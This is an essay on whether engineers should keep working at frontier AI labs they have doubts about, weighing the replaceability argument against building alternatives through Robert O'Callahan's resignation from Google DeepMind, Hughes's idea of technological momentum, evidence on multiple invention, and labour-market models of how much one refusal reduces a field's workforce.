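# Individual Career Choices, the Momentum of AI Development, and the Case for Building Something Else

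## The two arguments about working on AI one does not want

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) dislike the future they expect it to bring. Many defend carrying on with the replaceability argument, which holds that the work will go ahead with or without them, so their own part changes little. Others make the build-alternatives argument, which holds that people who dislike where a technology is heading should spend their working lives on a future they do want. The dispute is partly about ethics, namely what a person is responsible for when someone else would have done the same thing. But much of it depends on facts, such as how companies fill vacancies and how much one person's work speeds up research.

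Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer in New Zealand, acted on both sides of the question within a year. He joined Google in 2022 and came to work for Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, on tools for designing computer chips. In late 2025 he spent three weeks visiting DeepMind offices in several countries and asked colleagues about the threats he saw in AI: mass unemployment, human irrelevance and extinction. O'Callahan wrote in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (2025) that most of them thought they were moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that could do most of what people can do. He had prepared to rebut the claim that AGI would only complement human effort, but hardly anyone made it. His colleagues generally doubted that AGI would be good for humanity on balance, but they felt it was inevitable and reasoned that “if we don’t do it, someone else will,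 and we’ll probably do it better”.

This is one man's account of conversations he started himself, and he does not say how many there were. He had also heard that some of the people most opposed to AI had already left, which would bias his sample towards people who had found a reason to stay. Even so, he did not think he had met anyone strongly confident that we would avoid disasters and be glad of AGI.

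O'Callahan stayed too, for the time being, though he considered resigning almost every day. He stayed because his work seemed far removed from improvements in AI capability and would probably only add computing capacity over a fairly long period. He thought that he and his colleagues should weigh any good they did from inside against their “personal culpability” for speeding AI up. As a Christian, he expected God to weigh the same things, which made “someone else will” a weaker excuse.

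Ten months later he resigned. His blog, *Eyes Above The Waves* (2026), carries the letter under the title “Goodbye Google”, dated 24 September. In passages that the Financial Express quoted in *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, he wrote that his team aimed to make AI much cheaper and cut its latency (the delay before a system answers), which he did not think was good for people. He also wrote that moving to a Google project that did not speed up AI was “practically impossible”. On X, as translated by Infobae in *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026), he said that millions of people contribute to the acceleration, so his slowing down would have a minimal effect, but not zero, and that some of his skills were uncommon. He had considered trying to steer events from inside DeepMind, but judged that the effect did not look significant and noted that he could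 also have influence from outside. The letter also gave a reason that does not depend on impact. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, drawing on Business Insider, reported in *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) that he could not ignore the consequences of his work, because a follower of Jesus should not.

His job seems to have changed less than his judgement of it. In September he still said that he improved chip-design tools and did not work directly on AI capability, which is close to the reason he had given the previous November for staying. He said he had chosen his resignation date long before, to fit a hiking trip, and that it was unrelated to that month's other resignations. Those included Jacob Coxon's from the AI company Anthropic, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered.

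### The basic terms

Frontier labs, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, cheaper or faster. Safety research is work whose main aim is to make AI systems behave as intended and reduce the harm they do. A single project can be both, because the first definition depends on the work's effect and the second on its aim.

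Whether O'Callahan worked on AI capabilities depends on how "capability" is defined. If it means how clever a model is, he was right to say that he did not work on it directly. But if it also includes making AI cheaper and faster, a team designing chips for that purpose is doing capabilities work, however far removed it is from the people who train the models.

Researchers can also leave a frontier lab without leaving their kind of work. Josh Engels, a researcher on DeepMind's AGI safety team, left in the summer of 2026 to continue doing safety research at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier systems for dangerous abilities. He turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express reported in *‘We need more time’* (2026) that he would study where misaligned behaviour comes from in training.

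The replaceability argument relies most on the last term, counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an engineer would finish a chip-design tool in June, but if she resigned, her successor would finish an equally good one in August. If she stays, she builds the whole tool, but her counterfactual effect is only that it is finished two months sooner.

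### The arguments step by step

The replaceability argument, as an engineer with doubts might use it, runs like this:

1. If one engineer turns down the job, someone else will do the same work about as well and about as soon.
2. So the technology will arrive at about the same time, and in about the same form, whether or not that engineer works on it.
3. What counts against taking a job is the harm it adds, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
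4. So the harm that the engineer expects from the technology is little reason to turn the job down.

The step from premise 1 to premise 2 relies on the questionable assumption that a person affects a field only through the work itself, and that joining a company does nothing to attract investors, colleagues or competitors. Premise 3 is a moral claim, and O'Callahan effectively denies it in the remark about culpability.

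People find the first half believable because of how the industry works. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post, blames market competition and two companies' need to pay off their debts, and neither pressure eases when an employee leaves. O'Callahan described the situation as a set of prisoners' dilemmas, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. The startup Mechanize has defended a much stronger version in an essay, which is that technologies arrive in roughly a fixed order whatever people choose.

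This argument only permits the engineer to take the job. If it is right, the job is not especially harmful, but he still needs a reason to take it, such as the salary or an interesting problem. O'Callahan's colleagues went further when they said “we’ll probably do it better”. That adds the premise that a replacement would be less careful, and it supports the stronger conclusion that one ought to take the job. The added premise is hard to reconcile with premise 1, because if the replacement would do the work worse, it matters who has the job. If he would do it equally well, nobody gains by keeping him from having it. *The Singularity Paradox*, a commentary from The Algorithmic Bridge, describes lab employees who go to work because they believe that without them AI will kill everyone, which means they do not think they are replaceable.

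Both arguments can be true if “we” means the company. An engineer may be easy to replace within DeepMind even if DeepMind is more careful than its rivals. But then a reason for Google to stay in the race is not by itself a reason for any particular employee to stay at Google. If Google withdraws, competitors may take its market share, whereas if an engineer leaves, Google advertises the job.

The colleagues did not always treat the fact that someone else would do the work as reason enough to do it, either. When O'Callahan asked a number of them whether Google would follow OpenAI in offering erotic chat, some said they would quit if it did, even though other people would presumably have built the feature just as readily.

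The build-alternatives argument starts from the worker's own view of the future:

1. The worker expects a technology to lead to a future that she wants less than some other future still within reach.
2. There is work towards that other future which she is able to do and can afford to do.
3. Her work there would do more for the future she wants than anything she could do from inside the industry, even while others carry on with the technology.
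4. The hours she gives to one she cannot give to the other.
5. So she should work on the future she wants, and not on the technology that leads away from it.

This is compatible with the replaceability argument. Someone can accept that leaving a frontier lab will hardly affect it and still think that her work elsewhere will matter a good deal. O'Callahan came close to this position. He left even though he accepted that his effect on the pace of AI was tiny.

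Replaceability can also weaken the case for building something else. If somebody else would have started the same alternative project a few months later, starting it has little counterfactual effect. The case is therefore strongest when fewer able people are waiting to do the alternative work than the AI work. By this reasoning, a safety nonprofit with money but too few candidates is a better place to work than one that turns away dozens of applicants as good as the person it hires.

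It can also be hard to tell which future a piece of work will help bring about. O'Callahan wrote that he wanted his future work to be “unambiguously pro-human”. According to the Financial Express, he planned to keep maintaining two debugging tools, rr and Pernosco, and to study how AI agents debug code and whether better tools could make them more effective at it. This work may well be useful to programmers, but it may also make AI agents more capable, and it is not obvious how he would tell the two effects apart.

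### Three uses of “build the future you want instead”

People say this sentence to different listeners, and the premises it needs change with the listener.

The argument is advice when it is addressed to a worried worker. She already believes that the technology leads somewhere bad (premise 1), so she needs to know whether suitable work exists (premise 2) and whether it would achieve anything (premise 3). People who have followed such advice, or given it to themselves, have made very different choices. An older report in The Information describes an Nvidia engineer named Pantaleoni, who decided that a handful of very large companies drove the market for machine learning, gave up a substantial amount of unvested stock, and turned to studying the unintended effects of AI on society. “This was not the world I wanted to help build,” he said. The programmer Chad Whitacre went further and left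 technology altogether to live offline. In the letter that Willison (2026) quotes, Whitacre points to the Amish of Pennsylvania as people who preserve a way of life that others may need again. Engels went to a nonprofit that tests AI. “Building” describes these choices only loosely, and evidence that one of them changes anything is not evidence that the others do.

The same sentence can also be used to object to someone who keeps doing work he says he regrets. The objection is that he is inconsistent, and it rests on premises 1 and 4: by his own account the future he is helping to make is worse than another he could have worked for, and he has only one working life. The speaker also has to establish premise 2, that the man could leave. A specialist with a family and a visa tied to his employer may have a fair answer. Premise 3 can be quite weak for this objection, since an alternative that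 achieves little may still be better than helping with something one thinks harmful. The two arguments conflict here, because the natural defence is that someone else would do the work anyway.

When aimed at critics who only oppose AI, the sentence becomes a retort telling them to stop complaining and make something better. A critic outside the industry has no labour to withdraw from it, so premise 4 and the question of who would replace her are irrelevant. The argument depends entirely on an altered premise 3, that building does more for the future she wants than opposing does. She has a strong reply if the technology would destroy whatever she built. A workshop that designs software to assist human workers can survive next to a company that designs software to replace them, perhaps with fewer customers. But the workshop offers no protection against a system that escapes human control. Against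 such dangers, opposition in the form of law may have to come first, and O'Callahan himself argued in 2025 that good outcomes would require strong national and international regulation.

### From a job choice to a different future

By December 2026 some of the AI industry's leaders wanted to slow down, though their proposals had not been put into practice. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which, by Clark's summary, they asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. O'Callahan and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both signed it. In *Pacing consensus* (2026), Sloan quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved the alignment and monitoring of its systems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman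 backed him, while President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax and said that the country would not let AI development be held back. Amodei and Engels both worried that AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors. This is dangerous, and it would probably also make each human researcher's work matter less over time. Many people therefore now build systems that they think are advancing too fast. They can consistently ask for a joint slowdown while declining to slow down alone, provided that slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

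Whether refusing or leaving an AI job changes what gets built depends on how it affects employment, whether that slows progress, and how people use any extra time. When an engineer turns down or leaves a job, the employer fills the post, perhaps from a rival lab or from outside the field, so total employment in the field falls by somewhere between zero and one worker. A smaller workforce slows progress only if progress is limited by the supply of skilled people rather than by chips, money or research that AI can do by itself. A slower pace only delays the same technology a little unless somebody uses the extra time, for instance to make the systems safer, pass a law or bring another kind of product to market.

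The replaceability argument is an objection to an early step in this chain, from a refused job to a smaller workforce. The build-alternatives argument need not depend on the early steps, because a new project might change what gets built without slowing anyone down. But it works only if the project would reach enough people, or enough money, to matter. O'Callahan estimated that his own effect on the pace of AI was minimal but above zero. Even if he was exactly right, a marginally slower industry might still build the same things.

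## What technological momentum is and how far it depends on people

O'Callahan's colleagues at DeepMind felt that AGI was inevitable, and the replaceability argument gets much of its force from that feeling. If AI development doesn't depend on any single worker, one worker's leaving won't stop it. A well-known idea from Thomas Hughes, an American historian who studied how electric power spread through Western cities, may help explain what drives it. Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how a society can shape a young technology fairly easily but finds it harder to redirect once money, skills and institutions have gathered around it.

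This puts Hughes between technological determinists, who think that technologies arrive in roughly a fixed order whatever people choose, and social constructionists, who think that the groups with an interest in a technology settle what form it takes. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, illustrates social construction with the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century, sports cyclists, touring cyclists, elderly men and women wanted different things from a bicycle. Manufacturers built different machines for them, and the groups' relative power decided which machine survived. Hughes accepted much of this for a technology's early years. Determinism fits better later, when the factories and habits that have grown up around the winning design limit what anyone can choose.

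Hughes wrote in 1987 that large systems “do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum”, in a passage that Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts* quotes.

### What a system gathers as it grows

Hughes studied whole systems rather than single machines. His electrical system includes turbines, dynamos and high-voltage grids, but also utility managers, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) sets out the overlapping phases he thought such systems go through. Somebody invents and develops a device, other places adopt it, and the system grows in scale and scope. The system then gains momentum as earlier decisions begin to restrict later ones. It also takes on a local style that depends on geography, law and culture.

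In physics, momentum is mass times velocity, and Hughes applied both terms to technological systems. A system's velocity is its rate of growth. Its mass consists of machines and structures, together with companies, government agencies, professional societies and schools. The mass arises, he wrote, “especially from the organizations and people committed by various interests to the system”. Workers are therefore part of the mass that gives the system its momentum.

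The career of the American inventor Elmer Sperry shows how such commitments work. Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he repeatedly had to create a company as well as a device. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1980s interview with American Heritage, Hughes described large corporations as presiding over technologies with "high momentum" and said that many inventors at General Motors made minor adjustments to a car whose design tended to keep developing in the same direction. A friend of his, a major inventor, had an employer who encouraged him to leave and then paid for his workshop so that he could escape the company's conservatism. Hughes added that people with radical inventions fail more often than people with conservative ones, which is a serious consideration for anyone planning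 to leave a frontier lab and build something else.

Physical changes can hold a system in place even after people stop believing in it. The essay *Momentum* gives the example of the private car in the United States. Americans built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport. Few of the dense cities that buses and trolleys once served well remain, so even people who dislike cars have to drive to work.

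The Society Pages objects to the word "momentum" because it implies movement, while what Hughes describes often leads to paralysis, for which "lock-in" might be a better name. In AI, lock-in and the speed of progress depend on people differently. If every researcher stopped work tomorrow, companies would go on using the models they have, but the models would improve only as far as AI systems could improve them unaided. Lock-in can persist without new work, while the speed of progress depends on a constant supply of it, so a researcher's career affects speed more directly.

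Hughes thought that breaking a system's momentum took something on the scale of a war. Sovacool and colleagues also cite later work by the historian Richard Hirsh, who found that social and regulatory movements could alter momentum significantly when technological change came with them.

### London and Chicago

Hughes's comparison of Chicago and London shows how much people could shape electric power while it was new. Early in the twentieth century, a single system with several large turbine stations supplied Chicago. It used its capacity well, and its power was cheap. Greater London had 65 utilities and 70 generating stations, which ran 49 types of supply system at ten different frequencies. A Londoner might encounter a different kind of electricity at home, at the office and in the street lamps. Costs were high, and Londoners used little electricity compared with people in big American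 and German cities.

Hughes found from the original sources that British engineering was no worse than engineering abroad. British physics was highly regarded, the newer universities taught electrical engineering about as well as their foreign counterparts, and the small stations were well designed, some with American or German equipment.

The cause was a series of laws on electricity supply that Parliament passed from 1882 onwards. The laws kept utilities small because the British valued their local governments (vestries, parishes and counties), which could not regulate or buy out a utility that spread beyond their borders. The engineers' professional body protested that boundaries “mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin” should not limit the growth of electrical systems, but the limits remained for many years.

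Two cities with access to the same machines and the same science ended up with very different electrical systems, so the state of knowledge did not dictate the result. London still got electricity, but politics, acting through the law, changed the system's scale, cost and layout. London's engineers disliked the arrangement but built the small stations anyway, and in this account no engineer's refusal affected the outcome.

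Individual inventors appear in Hughes's history mainly in connection with what he called reverse salients, a military term he borrowed for the parts of a system that lag behind and hold back the rest. When shipbuilders changed to iron hulls and electric motors, the new magnetic fields disturbed ships' compasses, and longer-range guns made the errors more serious. An arms race funded research into the problem. By the eve of the First World War, several inventors, including Sperry, had introduced the gyrocompass, which is unaffected by magnetic fields. O'Callahan's chip-design team at Google was working on lagging parts in this sense, and so added to the industry's momentum. But others in the industry can also easily notice a lagging part, so several people are likely to work on it, which supports the colleague's argument that someone else will do the work.

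### What AI's momentum consists of

As of December 2026, AI has most of the things on Hughes's list. Companies have committed capital to data centres that will pay off only if demand for AI keeps growing. The blogger who blamed the pace of AI on two companies' debts was describing this part of the mass, and a company still owes its debt after the engineer who spent the money resigns.

The chips and the power supply last longer than any one model, but they are less specialised than they look. A data centre that trains general models can also run weather simulations or software that helps a radiologist read a scan. The hardware pushes the industry towards more computing, but has less influence on how that computing is used.

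Outside the industry, paying users also become committed to AI. A firm that has reorganised its accounts department around an AI model will pay to keep it and will resist a law that takes it away. Governments are committed too, because each fears that a rival state will pull ahead. President Trump's refusal to hold AI back shows this pressure. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to build it first.

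A career choice directly affects the remaining part, the trained staff. It affects the hardware a little if the person, like O'Callahan, works on chip-design tools. It hardly affects the debts, the customers or the rivalry between states, except through any influence the move has on investors and colleagues.

Staff may still account for a large part of the momentum. Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, argues that talent limits what money can buy in AI. *Technocalvinism*, his essay, says that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another five hundred million. This example involves a handful of people at the very top, so it is little evidence about a typical engineer. People can also work in the industry without agreeing with its course. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were part of the industry's momentum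 when they signed, and those who went back to work afterward still were.

### The case for a fixed order

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, go much further than Hughes. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that people will develop technologies in roughly a fixed way as well as a fixed order. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

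They start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. This determines only part of the order in which inventions appear, since many may be possible at any one time. So they add that inventors usually develop a technology soon after it becomes possible, and that several often do so at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. The authors estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

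Their other evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

They then address the objection that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power. They answer that a country can easily do without a technology when it has good substitutes, and that coal, oil, gas and dams also make electricity. They consider nuclear weapons the proper test, because those weapons have no substitute and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which failed when smugglers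 took the designs abroad, and the American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which it abandoned within five years. They admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

AI, they conclude, belongs with nuclear weapons, because AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them.

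The nuclear comparison is weaker than presented. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and many others could have built them but did not. Treaties, alliances and pressure helped determine which states have the bomb, though they did not abolish it. For someone worried about AI, most of what matters may be who has the technology and how many have it.

### The wheel, the llama and the charge of unfalsifiability

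Drago replies to the essay section by section, and his best-known example is the wheel. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that separated civilisations invented independently. But people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys and did not use them for transport. The Maya had no carts, even though they built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long.

Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas used llamas as pack animals even though a llama can pull a cart. The wheelbarrow is the better argument, because the llamas lived in the Andes and the toys come from Mesoamerica, so no one society is known to have had both the idea of the wheel and an animal to pull a cart. A cart that a llama can pull may also not be worth building in steep mountains. A determinist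 could say that the wheel was less useful in these places and that people followed their incentives. But then the order of inventions depends on local animals and terrain, which makes the claim that separate societies converge much looser.

Some of Drago's other cases concern loss and delay. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. An invention's effect also depends on context. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but Chinese needs thousands of characters, and the invention changed far less there than it did in Europe. Delays of over a thousand years weaken the claim that technology eventually gets past any obstacle, and they make that claim of little use to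 anyone planning a career.

Drago's more general complaint is that the theory is unfalsifiable, because if a society fails to develop something, the determinist can say either that the technology gave no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed. The treatment of cloning comes close to this. The charge is fair against the essay's claim about the long run, but a determinist could answer it by naming in advance a technology with a decisive advantage and a date by which somebody will have built it. The claim about AI almost does this, but it doesn't include a date.

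He also argues that people have changed the order before. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with money from donors who expected no return. These are good examples of choices that changed the timing, and Barnett and colleagues could accept most of them, since they grant that people can delay or hasten a technology. The energy case also took sustained public money, not just a few engineers changing jobs.

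Another reply from history is that one person's decision can matter enormously. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed. But Petrov's case differs from the engineer's because nobody else was waiting to make the judgement if he declined. His decision also affected the use of a technology that already existed, not its invention.

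The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to help “accelerate the inevitable”. This implies that engineers can change the timing, which is what a person declining a job could hope to affect. Drago thinks people who really believed in inevitability would not need to recruit, but someone can believe the outcome is fixed and still want it sooner.

Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, takes a position between the two in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*. He argues that people can probably do a lot to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that the major ones eventually appear in one form or another. Hughes's London example fits this view, as does Hughes's account of the first plutonium reactors. DuPont engineers wanted to cool them with gas, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and his colleague Eugene Wigner wanted water, which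 was chosen. The bomb project would have had a coolant in any case, but which one depended partly on who was involved.

### How often inventors duplicate each other

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time, and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, had 261 examples by 1961, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, and noted that people had been independently arriving at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

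These lists show that duplication happens but not how often, because they don't include the total number of inventions. A list of 148 duplicated inventions looks the same whether inventors made 200 inventions in the period or 20,000. The compilers also looked at famous inventions, because those had good records, and this makes duplication look more common than it is. Merton thought the lists were biased in the other direction and missed many duplicates. Kelly (2010) explains in *Convergence* that a researcher who hears that a rival has finished usually drops the project, so nobody records the duplicate that would have followed. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote that he did this when other authors took up his line of work. Both biases are real, and we cannot tell from the lists which is larger.

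Surveys avoid some of the trouble. Kelly cites a 1974 survey in which Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether others had ever anticipated their work. Forty-six per cent said once or twice, and 16 per cent said three times or more, so most had been anticipated at least once. But a scientist who is anticipated on two of 40 papers is still first on the other 38, and without that scientist, some of those might not have been written for a long time.

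The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, how many three, and so on. The numbers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent chance events produce. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are more or less interchangeable. But the pattern is awkward for the claim that discoveries are inevitable, because it implies that some possible discoveries are not made in a given period. If, for example, each possible discovery gets one discoverer on average, about 26 per cent will have two or more discoverers, 37 per cent exactly one, and 37 per cent none. Those with none cannot appear on any list.

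It is also hard to say when two inventions are the same. According to INSEAD Knowledge, social scientists argued over this for decades. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries, working in secret from one another, found the formula that tells engineers how much material a nuclear chain reaction needs. This is an unusually clear case of independent discovery. But the historian Spencer Weart found that four of the teams treated the formula only as theory. Two built it into their experiments, and one of those made a bomb. The fact that six teams found the formula therefore doesn't show that all six would have built the weapon.

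Clancy finds in *How common is independent discovery?* that duplication is relatively common for ideas known to be big and less common for the rest. This fits the condition Merton set in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, where he wrote that discoveries become “virtually inevitable” when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem. The second requirement is about people. Frontier AI meets it easily, since several rich companies want the same thing and know that the others want it too, but a neglected project with three people on it does not. So the evidence on multiple discovery supports the replaceability argument most where many people are already working, and least for the alternatives that a person might leave to build.

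### How long a withdrawal delays a discovery

Even where many teams are racing, losing one usually costs some time, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose that n teams pursue the same discovery independently. Each has a constant chance of success from one day to the next, equal to an average rate of r successes a year. One team alone would then take 1/r years on average. With n teams the chances add up, and the average wait for the first success is 1/(nr). If one team withdraws, the wait becomes 1/((n−1)r), so the average delay is:

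1/((n−1)r) − 1/(nr) = 1/(n(n−1)r)

If each team alone would take five years on average, the results are:

| Teams at the start | Average wait | Average wait after one withdraws | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years 6 months | 5 years | 2 years 6 months |
| 3 | 1 year 8 months | 2 years 6 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 1 year | 1 year 3 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 6 months 20 days | 20 days |

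The average delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of teams, but it never reaches zero. With five teams, there is a four in five chance that the team that withdraws would not have won, in which case its absence causes no delay. If it would have won, everyone waits another fifteen months on average.

The discussion so far concerns the loss of a whole team. In a field of five teams, losing a person who supplies one per cent of her team's rate delays the discovery by about 18 hours if nobody replaces her. That is in line with O'Callahan's estimate of his own effect.

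Patent disputes offer a rough check on the model. Kelly cites a study by the economist Adam Jaffe of cases in which two inventors claimed nearly the same invention. In 45 per cent of these cases, both could prove that they had a working prototype within six months of each other, and in 70 per cent, within a year. The two figures fit the model, since a constant chance of success that gives 70 per cent within a year also gives 45 per cent within six months. They imply an average gap of about ten months, which is how much later the invention would have arrived without the winner. The average gap for inventions in general is probably longer, because two inventors rarely end up in such a dispute unless they were close to begin with.

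The weakest part is the assumption that the teams are independent, which can make the estimated delay too long or too short. If all the teams are waiting for the same chips, they will tend to succeed soon after the chips arrive, and losing one team will cause less delay than the formula gives. Barnett and colleagues' account of GPT-4 fits this case. But teams also learn from each other. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and every rival could use it. If that group had never existed, the rate r would have been lower for all the other teams too, and the delay could have been much longer than the formula gives.

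Teams also contribute unequally. If one lab accounts for half of the total rate of success, its withdrawal doubles the expected wait, however many small labs are left. The assumption of a constant chance of success also suits a search for a lucky idea better than it suits engineering, where work accumulates. If five labs are all a few weeks from finishing the same system, losing one would hardly delay it.

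Where the lost team's resources go may matter more than any of this. Suppose that one of five equal labs closes and its engineers, chips and customers go to the other four. If each of the four becomes a quarter faster, the total rate is unchanged and there is no delay. If the engineers leave the field and the chips go to weather forecasting, the delay is still the full three months.

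## Who does the work when one person declines the job

A lab that closes causes little delay if its rivals hire its engineers and take over its chips. Similarly, the effect of one person declining a job depends on where other people go.

Suppose that Ruth, who writes software for a bank, turns down an offer from OpenAI. OpenAI instead hires its next choice, Omar, from Google DeepMind, and DeepMind replaces him with Lena, who worked at a company that makes accounting software. The remaining vacancy is at the accounting software company, outside the AI field. The field has as many workers as it would have had if Ruth had accepted, because Lena joined it instead of Ruth.

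The chain can also stop inside the field. If DeepMind finds nobody suitable at the pay it planned to offer, it may leave Omar's old post empty, and AI is then one worker short. Where the chain stops depends largely on pay. With Ruth out of the market, AI employers have one candidate fewer, and one of them will probably have to offer slightly more. Higher pay attracts some people from other industries, but some employers will decide that a post isn't worth filling at that price. A single refusal usually leaves the field with either one worker fewer or the same number, but we can work out the average loss.

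### The net loss fraction

When one person withdraws from a field, total employment in it falls by some fraction of a worker, called the net loss fraction. This fraction depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to pay. When pay rises by one per cent, the number of people willing to work in the field rises by s per cent and the number of workers that employers want falls by d per cent, where s is the elasticity of labour supply and d is the size of the elasticity of labour demand.

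Take a field of L workers where employers want exactly as many people as are willing to work at the going rate. One person withdraws, and pay rises by a small proportion p until the numbers match again. The higher pay brings in spL other people, so the number at work falls by 1 − spL. It also makes employers want dpL fewer workers. These must be equal:

1 − spL = dpL

So pL = 1/(s + d), and the fall in employment is:

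dpL = d/(s + d)

Suppose that the field has 10,000 workers, the elasticity of labour supply, s, is 2 and the elasticity of demand, d, is 0.5. When one person declines a job, pay rises by 0.004 per cent, which is $20 on a salary of $500,000. That draws in 0.8 of a worker on average, and employers cut 0.2 of a post, so for every five people who decline, four others come in. These values describe a field that people can easily enter from neighbouring industries, and in which employers cut relatively few posts when pay rises.

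Now suppose that few other people can do the work and that employers care more about its cost, so that s is 0.2 and d is 1. Pay rises by about 0.008 per cent, twice as much as before, but this draws in only 0.17 of a worker, so the net loss is about 0.83 of a worker.

Even $20 on a large salary can affect a decision. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014), in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, an essay for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that most individual refusals change nothing, but occasionally one leads an employer to change its plans. If a thousand refusals would remove 200 posts, each removes 0.2 of a post on average. The average effect doesn't depend on the size of the field. In a field ten times as large, the pay rise would be a tenth as big, but ten times as many people would face it. Trammell, in *Ethical consumerism*, makes the same point about shoppers: as an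 economy grows, one buyer's effect on prices shrinks towards zero, but her effect on the quantity supplied does not.

The harder problem is that economists know very little about s and d for single industries, so both worked cases are only illustrations. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites estimates of how readily nurses move to an individual hospital that range from 0.1 in one study to 3.8 in another. The figure for Norwegian teachers moving to an individual school is 1.4. Even good estimates like these would probably be too high for a whole field, because a nurse who changes hospitals adds to the new hospital's staff without increasing the total number of nurses.

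The formula also fails where something other than pay sets the number of jobs. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for doctors and barristers, so when one person declines a place, someone else takes it and the net loss is zero. At the opposite extreme, the programmer Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, describes firms that hire every qualified person they can find, such as the trading company Jane Street. Someone who turns down a job at a firm like that leaves it one worker short.

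Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Kuhn's essay in a comment that firms have to set their hiring bar somewhere. He expected the bar to rise slowly as people entered finance and fall as they left, which puts the number of jobs each entrant adds back between zero and one. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, also commented, and thought the number was typically between 0.2 and 0.8. Christiano's reply is convincing over several years, but over a few months a lab with a high bar may leave the job unfilled.

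Both worked cases probably occur in AI. A lab that needs someone to maintain its internal tools can recruit from banks, games studios and the rest of the software industry. Very few people have carried out a large training run, and it takes years for others to learn how, so s for that job is low now and will be higher later. O'Callahan's work on chip-design tools probably falls in between.

Labs can also replace workers with AI. If a lab's own models can write the code that Ruth would have written, the lab has less reason to raise pay to attract another person, so d is high and headcount may fall by nearly one, but the work still gets done. The net loss fraction measures headcount, so it will overstate how much work a refusal prevents when AI can do the task.

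### First choice and second choice

The discussion so far has assumed that all workers are equally good at the job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. If she doesn't take the job, someone slightly less efficient will take it and save perhaps nine. Sophie's counterfactual effect is then one life a week, and the same subtraction applies to work that a person thinks is harmful.

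For OpenAI, the gap that matters is the one between Ruth and Omar. For AI as a whole it is the gap between Ruth and Lena, because Omar would have been working in AI anyway. Call Ruth's output 1, the net loss fraction f, and the output of a typical newcomer m. The field then loses:

1 − (1 − f)m

If f is 0.2 and newcomers produce 70 per cent of what Ruth would have, the field loses 0.44 of her output, more than twice the loss in headcount. If f is 0.83, it loses about 0.88, barely more than the loss in headcount. So the quality gap matters most in fields where replacements are easy to find. This calculation assumes that Omar is about as productive at one lab as at another, and that employers replace people one for one. If OpenAI could make up for Ruth by hiring two weaker engineers, the loss would shrink towards f.

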